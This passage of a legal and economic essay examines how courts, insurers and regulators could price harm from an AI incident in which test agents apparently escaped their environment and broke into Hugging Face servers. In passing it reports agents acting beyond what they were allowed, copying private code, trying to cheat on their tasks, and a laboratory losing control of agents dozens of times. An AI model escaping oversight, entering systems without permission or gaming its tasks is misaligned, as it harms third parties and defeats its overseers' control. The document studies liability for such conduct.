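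Many injurers are in between, because they could find out more if they paid to. Suppose courts measured harm exactly, and a study could tell the laboratory which tests would put especially sensitive data at risk. The laboratory would then skip isolation for the $7 million tests, where isolation saves only $210,000, and add human review for the $32 million ones. This would save it an average of $41,600 per test, so it would buy a study that cost $20,000 per test but not one that cost $60,000. If courts always awarded the average harm, it would have no reason to buy either study.

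An AI developer is more like this laboratory than like the driver. OpenAI could not have known in June 2026 which customers Hugging Face would lose, but it could have known that agents practising break-ins would do more damage on the open internet than agents writing poems. Courts can draw such broad distinctions at little expense, and Kaplow expects a sensible legal system to do so, much as courts already award more for an aircraft collision than for a car crash.

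Average awards are less satisfactory as compensation. If every victim receives $12 million, one that lost $32 million may go bankrupt, while one that lost $7 million gains $5 million. Kaplow accepts that accuracy is valuable to victims who are uninsured and cannot easily absorb a loss, but courts would still have to weigh that value against the cost of measuring the harm.

The result favours the estimation version. Individual estimates can be badly wrong without weakening deterrence if the errors cancel out over many cases. The presumption version leads to too much precaution unless defendants can usually rebut it. If the laboratory can disprove the top figure in half of the less harmful attacks, it will still pay $22 million on average, almost twice the real harm. The break-even assumption in *Cessnock* may come closer to the average, because claimants whose ventures would have failed receive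 too much and those whose ventures would have succeeded receive too little.

But a court can set damages at the average harm only if it knows that average, and nobody yet knows it for AI incidents. That is a reason to measure the harm from the first few carefully. The evidence would come too late to affect the precautions in those cases, but it would help courts set awards in later ones.

Under negligence law, awards can be much less accurate than under strict liability and still produce the right precautions. Suppose courts require monitoring and isolation but not human review, and the laboratory knows this. Once it has both, it owes nothing even if its agents escape, so it has no reason to add human review, even with $32 million awards. If it stops at monitoring, it saves $240,000 but faces a 4% chance of paying an award. Isolation is therefore worthwhile if the award is above $6 million,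 or above $8 million if the laboratory can avoid paying for attacks that isolation would not have prevented. Under strict liability, the award has to be between $8 million and about $22 million to produce the right precautions. An award of $2 million is too low under either rule.

A generous presumption therefore does less harm to incentives when the claimant must also prove negligence, as long as companies know what the law requires. AI companies mostly do not know this yet. A laboratory that thinks a court might require human review may pay for it as a precaution, and high awards make this more likely. Kaplow notes that in some economic models of negligence people tend to take too much care, and that courts might counteract this by requiring slightly less care than would be ideal.

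### Who has a reason to collect evidence?

Courts will not learn the average unless somebody brings them evidence. Chiang (2017), in *The Information-Forcing Dilemma in Damages Law*, argues that strict and lenient standards of proof both have a serious drawback. If someone carelessly destroyed the *Mona Lisa*, a strict court would award the Louvre nothing, because the museum could not prove the painting's exact value. A lenient court would award its best guess, but claimants would then have little reason to gather evidence. Suppose a claimant has lost $50 million, and a court without good evidence is as likely to guess $90 million as $10 million. The claimant would receive $50 million on average with or without an expert, so it saves the expert's fee. Chiang accepts that a claimant who dislikes risk would still have some reason to pay for an expert.

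Chiang regards the distinction between fact and amount as a choice to be lenient, and thinks judges who regret that choice find ways around it. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a jury had awarded MCI $600 million, before tripling, because AT&T had unlawfully kept it out of parts of the telephone market. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial on damages because MCI had not separated those losses from the effects of lawful competition. The court described this as a failure to prove causation. But AT&T had certainly caused some loss, and in Chiang's view the court was asking for better proof of the amount. OpenAI could likewise argue that Hugging Face had not proved causation if it failed to separate customers who left because of the intrusion from those who left because of Nvidia.

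Moving the burden of proof to the defendant creates the opposite problem. When a copyright owner claims an infringer's profits, American law requires the owner to prove only the infringer's revenue, and the infringer must prove how much of it to deduct. In a case against the watchmaker Timex, a court pointed out that if a company such as General Mills copied someone's work, the owner could present the company's total revenue of $11.5 billion and "sit back". The court therefore required some evidence linking the copying to the profits, which returned part of the burden to the owner.

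Chiang's case against lenient courts seems too strong, because it assumes that claimants know no more about their losses than the court does. Suppose losses of $6 million, $9 million and $12 million are equally common, and each company knows its own. The court starts by awarding $9 million to anyone without evidence. A company that lost $12 million will pay up to $3 million to prove it. Once these companies prove their losses, the rest have lost $7.5 million on average, so the court should lower its award to $7.5 million. A company that lost $9 million will then pay up to $1.5 million to prove its loss too.

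A court can therefore accept rough estimates and still reward claimants who produce evidence, as long as it treats missing evidence as a sign that the loss was probably small. Chiang considers awards above zero but below the best guess, and objects that judges have no principle to justify them. Inferring a smaller loss from missing evidence would supply that principle, at least for claimants who could have obtained better evidence at a reasonable price.

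A top-of-range presumption gives claimants a reason to avoid gathering evidence. If the hosting company surveyed its 400 lost customers, their answers could only reduce its $20 million award. Generous awards may also make victims careless. Chiang notes that potential victims take too few precautions if they expect to recover more than their loss. A platform that could charge someone else for every lost customer would have less reason to fix its security flaws.

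The same presumption gives developers a reason to keep good logs. In the laboratory example, top-of-range awards raised the cost of a test from $440,000 to $552,000. Logs that could prove the actual harm after every attack would bring the cost back down, so the laboratory would pay up to $112,000 per test for them. If courts instead awarded the average when there were no logs, keeping logs would save nothing overall, because they would lower the awards for less harmful attacks by as much as they raised the awards for the worst ones.

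That calculation assumes strict liability. In a negligence case, logs may also prove that the developer was careless, as OpenAI's record of the June alert might, and a developer worried about this may keep fewer logs. Adjusting damages can't fully correct this incentive, so courts or legislators would also need to impose a duty to keep logs or provide a remedy for evidential damage.

Chiang proposes that courts demand evidence only if it is worth more to society than it costs, and only from whichever side can produce it more cheaply. He admits that judges could rarely calculate either amount. Some lawyers object that the second test hardly matters, because discovery gives both sides access to the same documents. Chiang replies that this is true only of documents that already exist. Discovery can't produce logs that OpenAI never kept or a customer survey that Hugging Face never ran. His test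 would give each company a reason to create those records in time.

### Does liability punish candour?

AI companies also create evidence by publishing warnings about their own products. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, call such candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because it shows that a company foresaw the danger. They expect companies' lawyers to push for blander statements. If that happens, liability could make AI less safe, since other laboratories would learn less from mistakes like OpenAI's.

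VandeHei and Allen also report the likely defence, that the laboratories spoke often about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them. That defence would help OpenAI less than a company that had acted on its own warnings, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert.

Staying silent about a danger protects a company less than it seems to. A company is negligent if it ignores a danger it should have known about, even if it never mentioned the danger in public. Its internal messages are also open to discovery, and a jury may think worse of the company if they show it was worried while it was publicly optimistic.

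The law can protect some kinds of candour without excusing the company. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. This might exclude evidence that OpenAI improved its monitoring, although many courts would still admit the company's analysis of what went wrong. Congress has gone further in aviation by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash in a lawsuit for damages, though they can still prove the same facts independently. A similar rule could cover official investigations of AI incidents.

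Some evidence from medicine suggests that honesty may even reduce lawsuits. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation, the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. Patients may also want an apology as much as money, which is less likely to be true of a company whose code an agent has copied.

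Warnings before an incident mostly affect liability, where the wrongdoer rule does not apply. A report after the incident can reduce the damages by ruling out the worst possibilities. OpenAI's finding that its agents opened five customer datasets would help it if a court might otherwise presume that they had opened every dataset within reach. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a commentary on the intrusion, the law firm Clyde & Co singled out OpenAI's decision to disclose it and expected this kind of transparency to become more important. But a judge has less reason to believe a report's account of the limits of the harm if the report leaves out awkward details.

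### Insurance for losses nobody can price

Many companies expect an insurer to pay if they lose a lawsuit. To set a price, the insurer needs to know the average loss, as a court does, and also how often losses occur. If the invented laboratory uses monitoring and isolation, its expected damages per test are 1% of $12 million, or $120,000, so an insurer could charge that plus its own costs. An insurer that knew only that the average was between $7 million and $32 million would not know whether to charge $70,000 or $320,000.

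Insurers have that problem with AI. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, they are excluding AI from liability policies because they cannot price a risk with almost no history of losses. Until recently, many policies did not mention AI, so insurers may have covered it by accident and could owe money for losses they never priced. The industry calls this "silent" cover. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report, with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI among its co-authors, that found such exposure in policies for cyberattacks, general liability, technology errors, and claims against directors and officers.

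Several large insurers have responded by withdrawing coverage. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some of the exclusions took effect in January 2026. That month the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. The insurer Berkley has excluded AI completely from some of its policies.

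The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are replacing policies that are silent on AI with ones that address it explicitly, more often to exclude the risk than to cover it. But several insurers, including CFC, have added explicit AI cover, and a specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected others to charge an extra premium instead of refusing the risk. Broad exclusions are hard to sell when nearly every business uses AI.

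AI exclusions may also be hard to apply. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported concerns from two executives at Marsh, a large insurance broker. Nick Studer said that AI is often one part of a familiar risk and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. John Doyle, the chief executive, said that there had been very few claims so far and that the industry needed to understand how the risks add up.

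Doyle's point about how the risks add up matters because thousands of companies may use the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $12 million claim each year. It expects to pay $120 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will almost never have more than 20 claims, or $240 million. If they all result from a single flaw in a shared model, it will usually pay nothing but has a 1% chance each year of owing $12 billion. The average is the same, but the $12 billion year could bankrupt the insurer, so it would not sell those policies at an ordinary price even if it had a good estimate of the average loss.

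A rule that presumes damages at the top of the range would make claims larger and harder to predict, giving insurers another reason not to offer cover. Awards based on evidence would gradually give insurers the loss history they lack, though confidential settlements would not add to it. Victims may have their own insurance, and an insurer that paid for Hugging Face's response could usually try to recover the money from OpenAI. However, Clyde & Co noted that cyber insurers have yet to decide whether an intrusion by an AI model counts as an ordinary cyberattack.

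CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* presents insurers' withdrawal mainly as a danger to progress, but it could also weaken deterrence. An insurer can require monitoring before it sells a policy, and a company without insurance loses that outside check. A rich company will still be careful because it would have to pay the award itself. But a start-up with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than $5 million, whatever the court awards. In the laboratory example, isolating the test would save the start-up only $150,000 in expected damages, so it would not spend the $240,000 needed to isolate it. A victim who lost $12 million would have at least $7 million in losses left uncompensated. Raising the award to $32 million would not change either result.

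## Other ways to fix a sum without measuring the harm

A court that applies the wrongdoer rule still has to estimate a loss, however roughly. Other remedies base the sum on something easier to measure, such as the number of violations or the defendant's profit. They can therefore apply even when nobody can estimate the harm, but the victim may receive none of the money.

| Remedy | What determines the sum | Who usually receives it |
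|---|---|---|
| Statutory damages | A range in a statute, times the number of works, people or violations | The victim |
| Civil penalties | A maximum in a statute, times the number of violations | The government |
| Disgorgement | The wrongdoer's gain | The victim or a public fund |
| Punitive damages | How badly the defendant behaved, and what would deter it | The victim, who in some states must share it |

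### Statutory damages

American copyright law lets an owner claim statutory damages instead of proving a loss. A court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. In the best-known AI case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued the maker of the Claude models, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books but could not keep a library of pirated ones. That September, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement covering about 482,000 books.

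| | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before legal fees | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful copying | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Nobody had to establish how many sales an author had lost to a pirated copy, which might have been one or none. Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle, because a jury award of only $6,000 per book would have cost it almost twice as much as settling.

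Owners still have to prove that they own the work and that the defendant copied it. They must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, usually before the copying began. The registration requirement and duplicate files explain much of the drop from seven million copies to fewer than half a million books.

OpenAI's agents copied four private code repositories. If a court counted each as one work, Hugging Face could claim a total of $3,000 to $120,000 for ordinary infringement without showing that anyone had used the code. But companies rarely register code they want to keep secret, and OpenAI would argue that it did not do the copying itself. Even if Hugging Face won, the range would be the same for a few trivial scripts as for its most valuable code.

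Privacy statutes can make the wrong company pay. California lets people claim roughly $100 to $750 each, without proving a loss, when a thief takes certain personal data, but the claim is against the business whose poor security let the thief in. If the July agents had taken users' passwords, those users might have been able to claim a fixed sum from Hugging Face but not from OpenAI.

Even when the sum is fixed, claimants may still have to prove some harm. Most of the people in *TransUnion* lost their statutory damages because they could not show a concrete injury. The Constitution also forbids sums wholly out of proportion to the offence, though this limit is loose. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 each to two sisters whom a railway had overcharged by 66 cents.

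A legislature could write a price list for AI incidents, with a charge of, say, $50,000 for each server that an agent enters without permission. OpenAI would owe $2.05 million for the 41 servers at Hugging Face, which a court could count from the agent traces. If the price matched the average harm, it would deter developers about as well as exact damages. But a developer would owe only $50,000 if its agent entered one server and copied a $50 million design. Legislators would also have to guess the average, since they have no more data on AI incidents than the courts do.

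### Civil penalties and Meta's $25 billion

On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to pay the state $25 billion. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Facebook had shared the data of as many as 87 million users with Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that used it to build psychological profiles of voters. New Mexico sued over what Facebook had told the public about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and did not try to measure how much the data sharing had harmed anyone.

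Knauth and Jones (2026) reported in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading and multiplied them by their potential audience in the state. That produced more than 43 million violations, an average of about 1.7 million people for each statement. New Mexico had only 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020.

New Mexico law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. According to the Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026), Judge Mathew calculated a total of $219,498,600,000 at that maximum. The judge thought the maximum was justified but cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation according to Hendricks's *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026). The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had proposed no more than $3.45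 billion.

The sum depends much more on what counts as one violation than on any evidence of harm. The middle row of the table is a hypothetical alternative based on the judge's finding that apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans.

| One violation for each | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Person whose data such an app touched | 1.1 million | $5.5 billion |
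| Person whom each statement may have reached | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

Meta is expected to appeal. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Jones that the count of violations is the most vulnerable part of the judgment. The state did not prove that any particular person had seen a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suspected double counting and asked how often the same company can dupe one person. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law was more cautious, saying that a penalty's size is not enough to overturn it when the statute allows a charge for every wilful violation.

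The state could use *Armory* to argue that Meta should not benefit from the uncertainty, because Meta ran the platform and was in a better position than New Mexico to know who had read what. This would be persuasive if the state were seeking compensation. But a penalty is a punishment, and courts are usually reluctant to presume the facts that justify one.

Meta also relies on the constitutional ban on excessive fines, which requires courts to decide whether a penalty is grossly disproportionate to the offence. Answering that requires some of the measurement that civil penalties are supposed to avoid. The award comes to more than $22,000 for each of the 1.1 million people, and Goldman finds it implausible that Meta did so much financial harm. According to Hendricks, Meta paid $459 million last summer to resolve cases from 46 other states and two territories. That is less than 2% of what New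 Mexico alone won. A reduction on appeal therefore seems likely. But the state should find it easier to defend a large sum because Mathew found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them.

None of the $25 billion would go directly to the people whose data the apps handled, because New Mexico's constitution reserves these penalties for school construction and other capital projects. That matters less if the purpose is deterrence, but the deterrent effect is also uncertain. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion last year, and its shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Investors may already have expected a penalty, or may expect the appeal to succeed.

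Olson (2026) points out in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* that much of the scandal became public nearly ten years ago, and that a product can change the world before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate. AI companies may be more exposed than Meta was, because legal experts think Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text that a model writes itself.

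### Taking away the gain

Disgorgement bases the sum on the wrongdoer's profit instead of the victim's loss. If a rival secretly uses a company's designs and makes $8 million from them, a court can order the rival to hand over the $8 million even if the company cannot prove its own loss. The owner of an egg-washing machine won a case of this kind in Washington state in 1946. He had put the machine in storage, and a neighbouring company used it once a week for three years without asking. He had lost almost nothing, so the court looked instead at the wages the company had saved by not washing the eggs by hand.

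The wrongdoer rule applies in a different form to awards based on the defendant's gain. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on restitution, the claimant must supply evidence for a reasonable approximation of that gain, and the defendant bears the remaining uncertainty about its net profit. A company usually knows its own costs, so putting this burden on it is easier to justify than making it disprove a stranger's loss.

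A sum based on what OpenAI gained from the failed test would probably be small. Its agents used Hugging Face's machines without permission, as the company in Washington used the egg washer. But if they had used all 41 servers for two and a half days, at a hypothetical rent of $5 an hour per server, the bill would be only $12,300. The test results were probably worth little as a measure of skill, because the agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI did learn a great deal about how its safeguards fail, but it would be odd to charge a company for learning from its mistakes.

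Money saved on precautions is a better basis for the sum. The hypothetical laboratory from the discussion of deterrence saved $240,000 each time it skipped isolation, and each test without isolation had a 4% chance of leading to an attack. If the laboratory had to give up only the saving from a test that led to an attack, it would expect to lose 4% of $240,000, or $9,600, per test, so it would keep skipping isolation.

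A court could instead take the savings from every test that the laboratory ran without isolation. Those savings would reach $12 million after 50 tests, but the laboratory would have a 13% chance of getting that far without an attack. Disgorgement works well when the wrong itself produces the profit, but poorly when the wrong is a gamble that usually succeeds, unless regulators can also catch companies whose gambles have not yet failed.

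The largest possible gain comes from releasing a model earlier. Suppose skipping isolation let a laboratory release a model two weeks early, and those weeks brought in $200 million of profit. If a court took all of it, the award would far exceed the harm from most incidents. The laboratory would reply that the profit came from years of research, and that isolation would have delayed the release by only two days. American courts also usually reserve disgorgement of profits for defendants who knew they were interfering with someone else's rights, so a claim based on carelessness alone would probably fail before the court calculated the profit.

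### Charging for disasters that have not happened

Punitive damages have no fixed relation to the claimant's loss, so a court could use them to cover harm that falls outside the lawsuit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to use them for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer academic article, he argues that compensation alone leaves AI companies too willing to take such risks, because no court will hear a claim after human extinction and even a smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible.

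His solution is to collect the money early. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that resembles a possible catastrophe, the developer would pay for the accident and also for the risk it took of something much worse. Weil wants the calculation to give heavy weight to how closely the two are connected. A simple formula with that feature is:

punitive damages = (expected uninsurable harm ÷ probability of an ordinary accident) × elasticity

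The elasticity is the percentage fall in the uninsurable risk when precautions reduce the risk of an ordinary accident by 1%. Suppose the laboratory now uses monitoring and isolation, so that each test has a 1% chance of an ordinary attack costing $12 million and a one in ten million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected catastrophic harm is then $1 million per test. With an elasticity of one, the laboratory would owe $100 million in punitive damages after an ordinary attack, on top of the $12 million.

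This would change the laboratory's decision about human review, which costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of an attack from 1% to 0.1%. Review would save the laboratory $1,008,000 in expected damages instead of $108,000. If review also cuts the risk of catastrophe by 90%, that saving equals the average harm it prevents. The laboratory would therefore pay for review, which is the right decision because review prevents more harm than it costs.

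Nobody has the data to check the estimate of one in ten million, yet the punitive damages depend heavily on it. An expert who put the odds at one in a million would raise the damages from $100 million to $1 billion. An elasticity of 0.1 would instead reduce them from $100 million to $10 million. Courts that struggle to value Hugging Face's lost customers would have to value a disaster that has never occurred. Weil's proposal avoids the error of treating an unmeasurable risk as zero, but it gives a judge much less evidence than the cinema receipts provided in *Bigelow*.

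Readers of Weil's summary raised another problem, which is that a company could pay to prevent the embarrassing small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk. In the example, the laboratory would still save $1,008,000 if human review stopped only clumsy attacks and left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Weil agrees that this is a danger, and he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

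He also concedes that the approach would not work well if companies expected few smaller accidents before a catastrophe. The July intrusion suggests that at least some such accidents occur, because it looks more like a small version of the disasters Weil has in mind than a chatbot's false statement does.

Existing law is a serious obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for calculating them from harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than persuading judges, but legislation cannot remove the constitutional limits. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be valid, and it ruled in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. If the compensation were $12 million, a punitive award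 of $100 million would be just within the ratio, and one of $1 billion would far exceed it.

Weil also wants legislators to require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities grow. This would price the risk before a test rather than after an accident, and the developer would have to persuade an insurer that the test was safe enough. Insurers are currently pulling back from such coverage, so the requirement might amount to a ban on some tests.

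Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has argued since 2003 for "societal damages", which charge a defendant for harm it has already done to people who are not in court. Weil wants to charge for harm that might have happened. Suppose an intrusion forces a million users to spend half an hour each replacing access tokens, and their time is worth $30 an hour. Each user loses $15, which is too little for anyone to sue over, but together they lose $15 million. A court could add the $15 million to one claimant's award and send it to a fund for the others.

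Some American states already divide punitive awards in a similar way. Oregon, for example, takes 70% of each award. In 2002 the Supreme Court of Ohio let a man keep $10 million of a $30 million punitive award against the insurer that had stopped paying for his late wife's cancer treatment, and directed the rest, after legal fees, to cancer research.

Societal damages would suit the lost half-hours better than lost public trust, because a court can at least estimate how many users replaced a token. The Supreme Court's 2007 ruling is again a problem, although Sharkey can answer that societal damages are meant to compensate the absent victims rather than punish the defendant. OpenAI would reply that it never had a chance to question those victims, some of whom might have replaced their tokens anyway.

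Congress could change the liability rules for AI companies. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties want to impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies a stronger reason to combat attacks by rogue agents. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law. Such laws could spare a claimant from having to prove negligence, but the claimant would still have to prove the amount of the loss unless Congress also fixed a sum.

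### California's lawsuit

California's case against OpenAI combines several of these remedies. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)) and sued seven weeks later. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair-competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

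Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that it missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the intrusion, and says it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it could hurt OpenAI in court, because it is hard to call a risk unforeseeable when every laboratory had identified it.

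The complaint does not ask for damages, so Bonta does not have to prove what Hugging Face or anyone else lost. Under the unfair-competition law, a court can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the maximum depends on how violations are counted, as in the Meta case. Counting each of 80 escapes as a violation would cap the penalty at $200,000. Counting each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered would raise the cap to $44 million. If each of ten million Californians who might have seen a single misleading promise about safety counted as a violation, the cap would be $25 billion.

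A California appeals court has been stricter about proof than the jury in New Mexico. In 2022 it cut a penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants from $344 million to $302 million, because the state had counted conversations between sales staff and doctors without evidence of what the staff had said. Bonta will probably find it easier to prove what OpenAI said, because its statements are published, though he may still have to show how many people they reached.

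He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its risky practices. Since 2024, a California statute has let the attorney general seek disgorgement in unfair-competition cases, with the money going to a fund for victims of consumer fraud. It will be difficult to separate the profits of unsafe testing from those of everything else OpenAI does.

Under the nuisance claim, a court could order OpenAI to abate, or remove, the danger. A court can also order a defendant to pay for abatement, and the cost of abatement then determines the sum. News From The States reported that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund in a separate case about children's safety. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that a jury dealt with civil penalties in an earlier phase of the case, and that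 the judge then held a trial without a jury. In California, a judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from houses. The companies settled for $305 million after an appeals court limited the order to older houses.

An abatement fund for lead paint can pay to repair houses that can be counted, but it is less clear what a fund would pay for after an AI intrusion that has already ended. It might pay for outside audits of OpenAI's test environments or better security at the companies OpenAI's agents are most likely to reach. Bonta's complaint supports the second use, since he argues that others should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments. OpenAI would answer that those companies need protection from ordinary criminals anyway.

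The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on Bonta's claims. On 22 November he accused OpenAI in his weekly newsletter of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also faces state lawsuits over harm from its public products. Florida's, filed in June over ChatGPT, seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages and disgorgement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

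### Injunctions, computing power and mediation

In the private lawsuit over the intrusion, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, is seeking no compensation from OpenAI. It sued on 29 September for an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires certain conduct. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's unfair-competition and computer-access laws, partly by disabling its agents' safeguards and giving them tasks that they could not solve as intended.

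LASST says it had to divert staff time and resources to the incident. It probably says this to establish its right to sue. A private claimant under the unfair-competition law must have lost money or property, and in 2023 the Supreme Court of California accepted that a medical association had met this test by spending staff time on an insurer's new policy. LASST therefore needs to prove only that it lost something, not how much, because the law does not offer private claimants damages.

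An injunction is attractive when nobody can price the harm, since it aims to prevent the next incident. But the order has to be precise enough for a judge to enforce. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission. OpenAI would say it never did so knowingly, and could make the same argument after another escape. An order to isolate every test of hacking skills would be easier to enforce, though a judge would have to define isolation and update the definition as the technology changed. Neither order would compensate Hugging Face for the cost of responding to the intrusion.

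Delangue did not have to prove a loss to request $100 million of computing power, because he was not making a legal claim. He also specified that it should go to people building cyber defences on Hugging Face's platform. By late July OpenAI had not agreed to provide the computing power or release the agent traces, and The Next Web thought OpenAI had little incentive to do either. Providing the computing power would have set a price for a type of accident that is likely to happen again.

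Even the size of the request is uncertain. At the hourly processor cost of OpenAI's own investigation, $100 million would buy 20 million to 75 million hours. Supplying the hours would also cost OpenAI less than $100 million if the company valued them at the price it charges customers. A settlement would need to specify the type of processor, the number of hours and a deadline for supplying them.

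JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* proposes mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. JAMS, an American company that provides mediators and arbitrators, has a commercial interest in the idea. The essay argues that lawsuits are poorly suited to incidents like this one because only a few engineers on each side understand what happened and a damages award does not prevent the next escape. Engineers from both companies could instead meet with neutral experts and agree on an account of the incident without publishing trade secrets.

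They could also agree on terms that a court would find hard to order. OpenAI might promise to notify any company within hours if OpenAI's agents reach its systems, or to give verified security teams access to models that will analyse real attack code. Both would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it did not know whose agents had broken in and the safety filters on commercial models blocked its investigation.

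The essay accepts that mediation cannot replace courts, regulators or independent investigations, and cannot decide the rights of people who were not present. A user whose token the agents copied would have no say in the agreement. The terms also depend on what each side expects to happen if mediation fails. If OpenAI's lawyers think Hugging Face could prove only the cost of its response in court, they have little reason to offer much more. A credible claim for lost customers would strengthen Hugging Face's position. And if the companies kept their agreement confidential, lawyers for the next victim could not learn from it.
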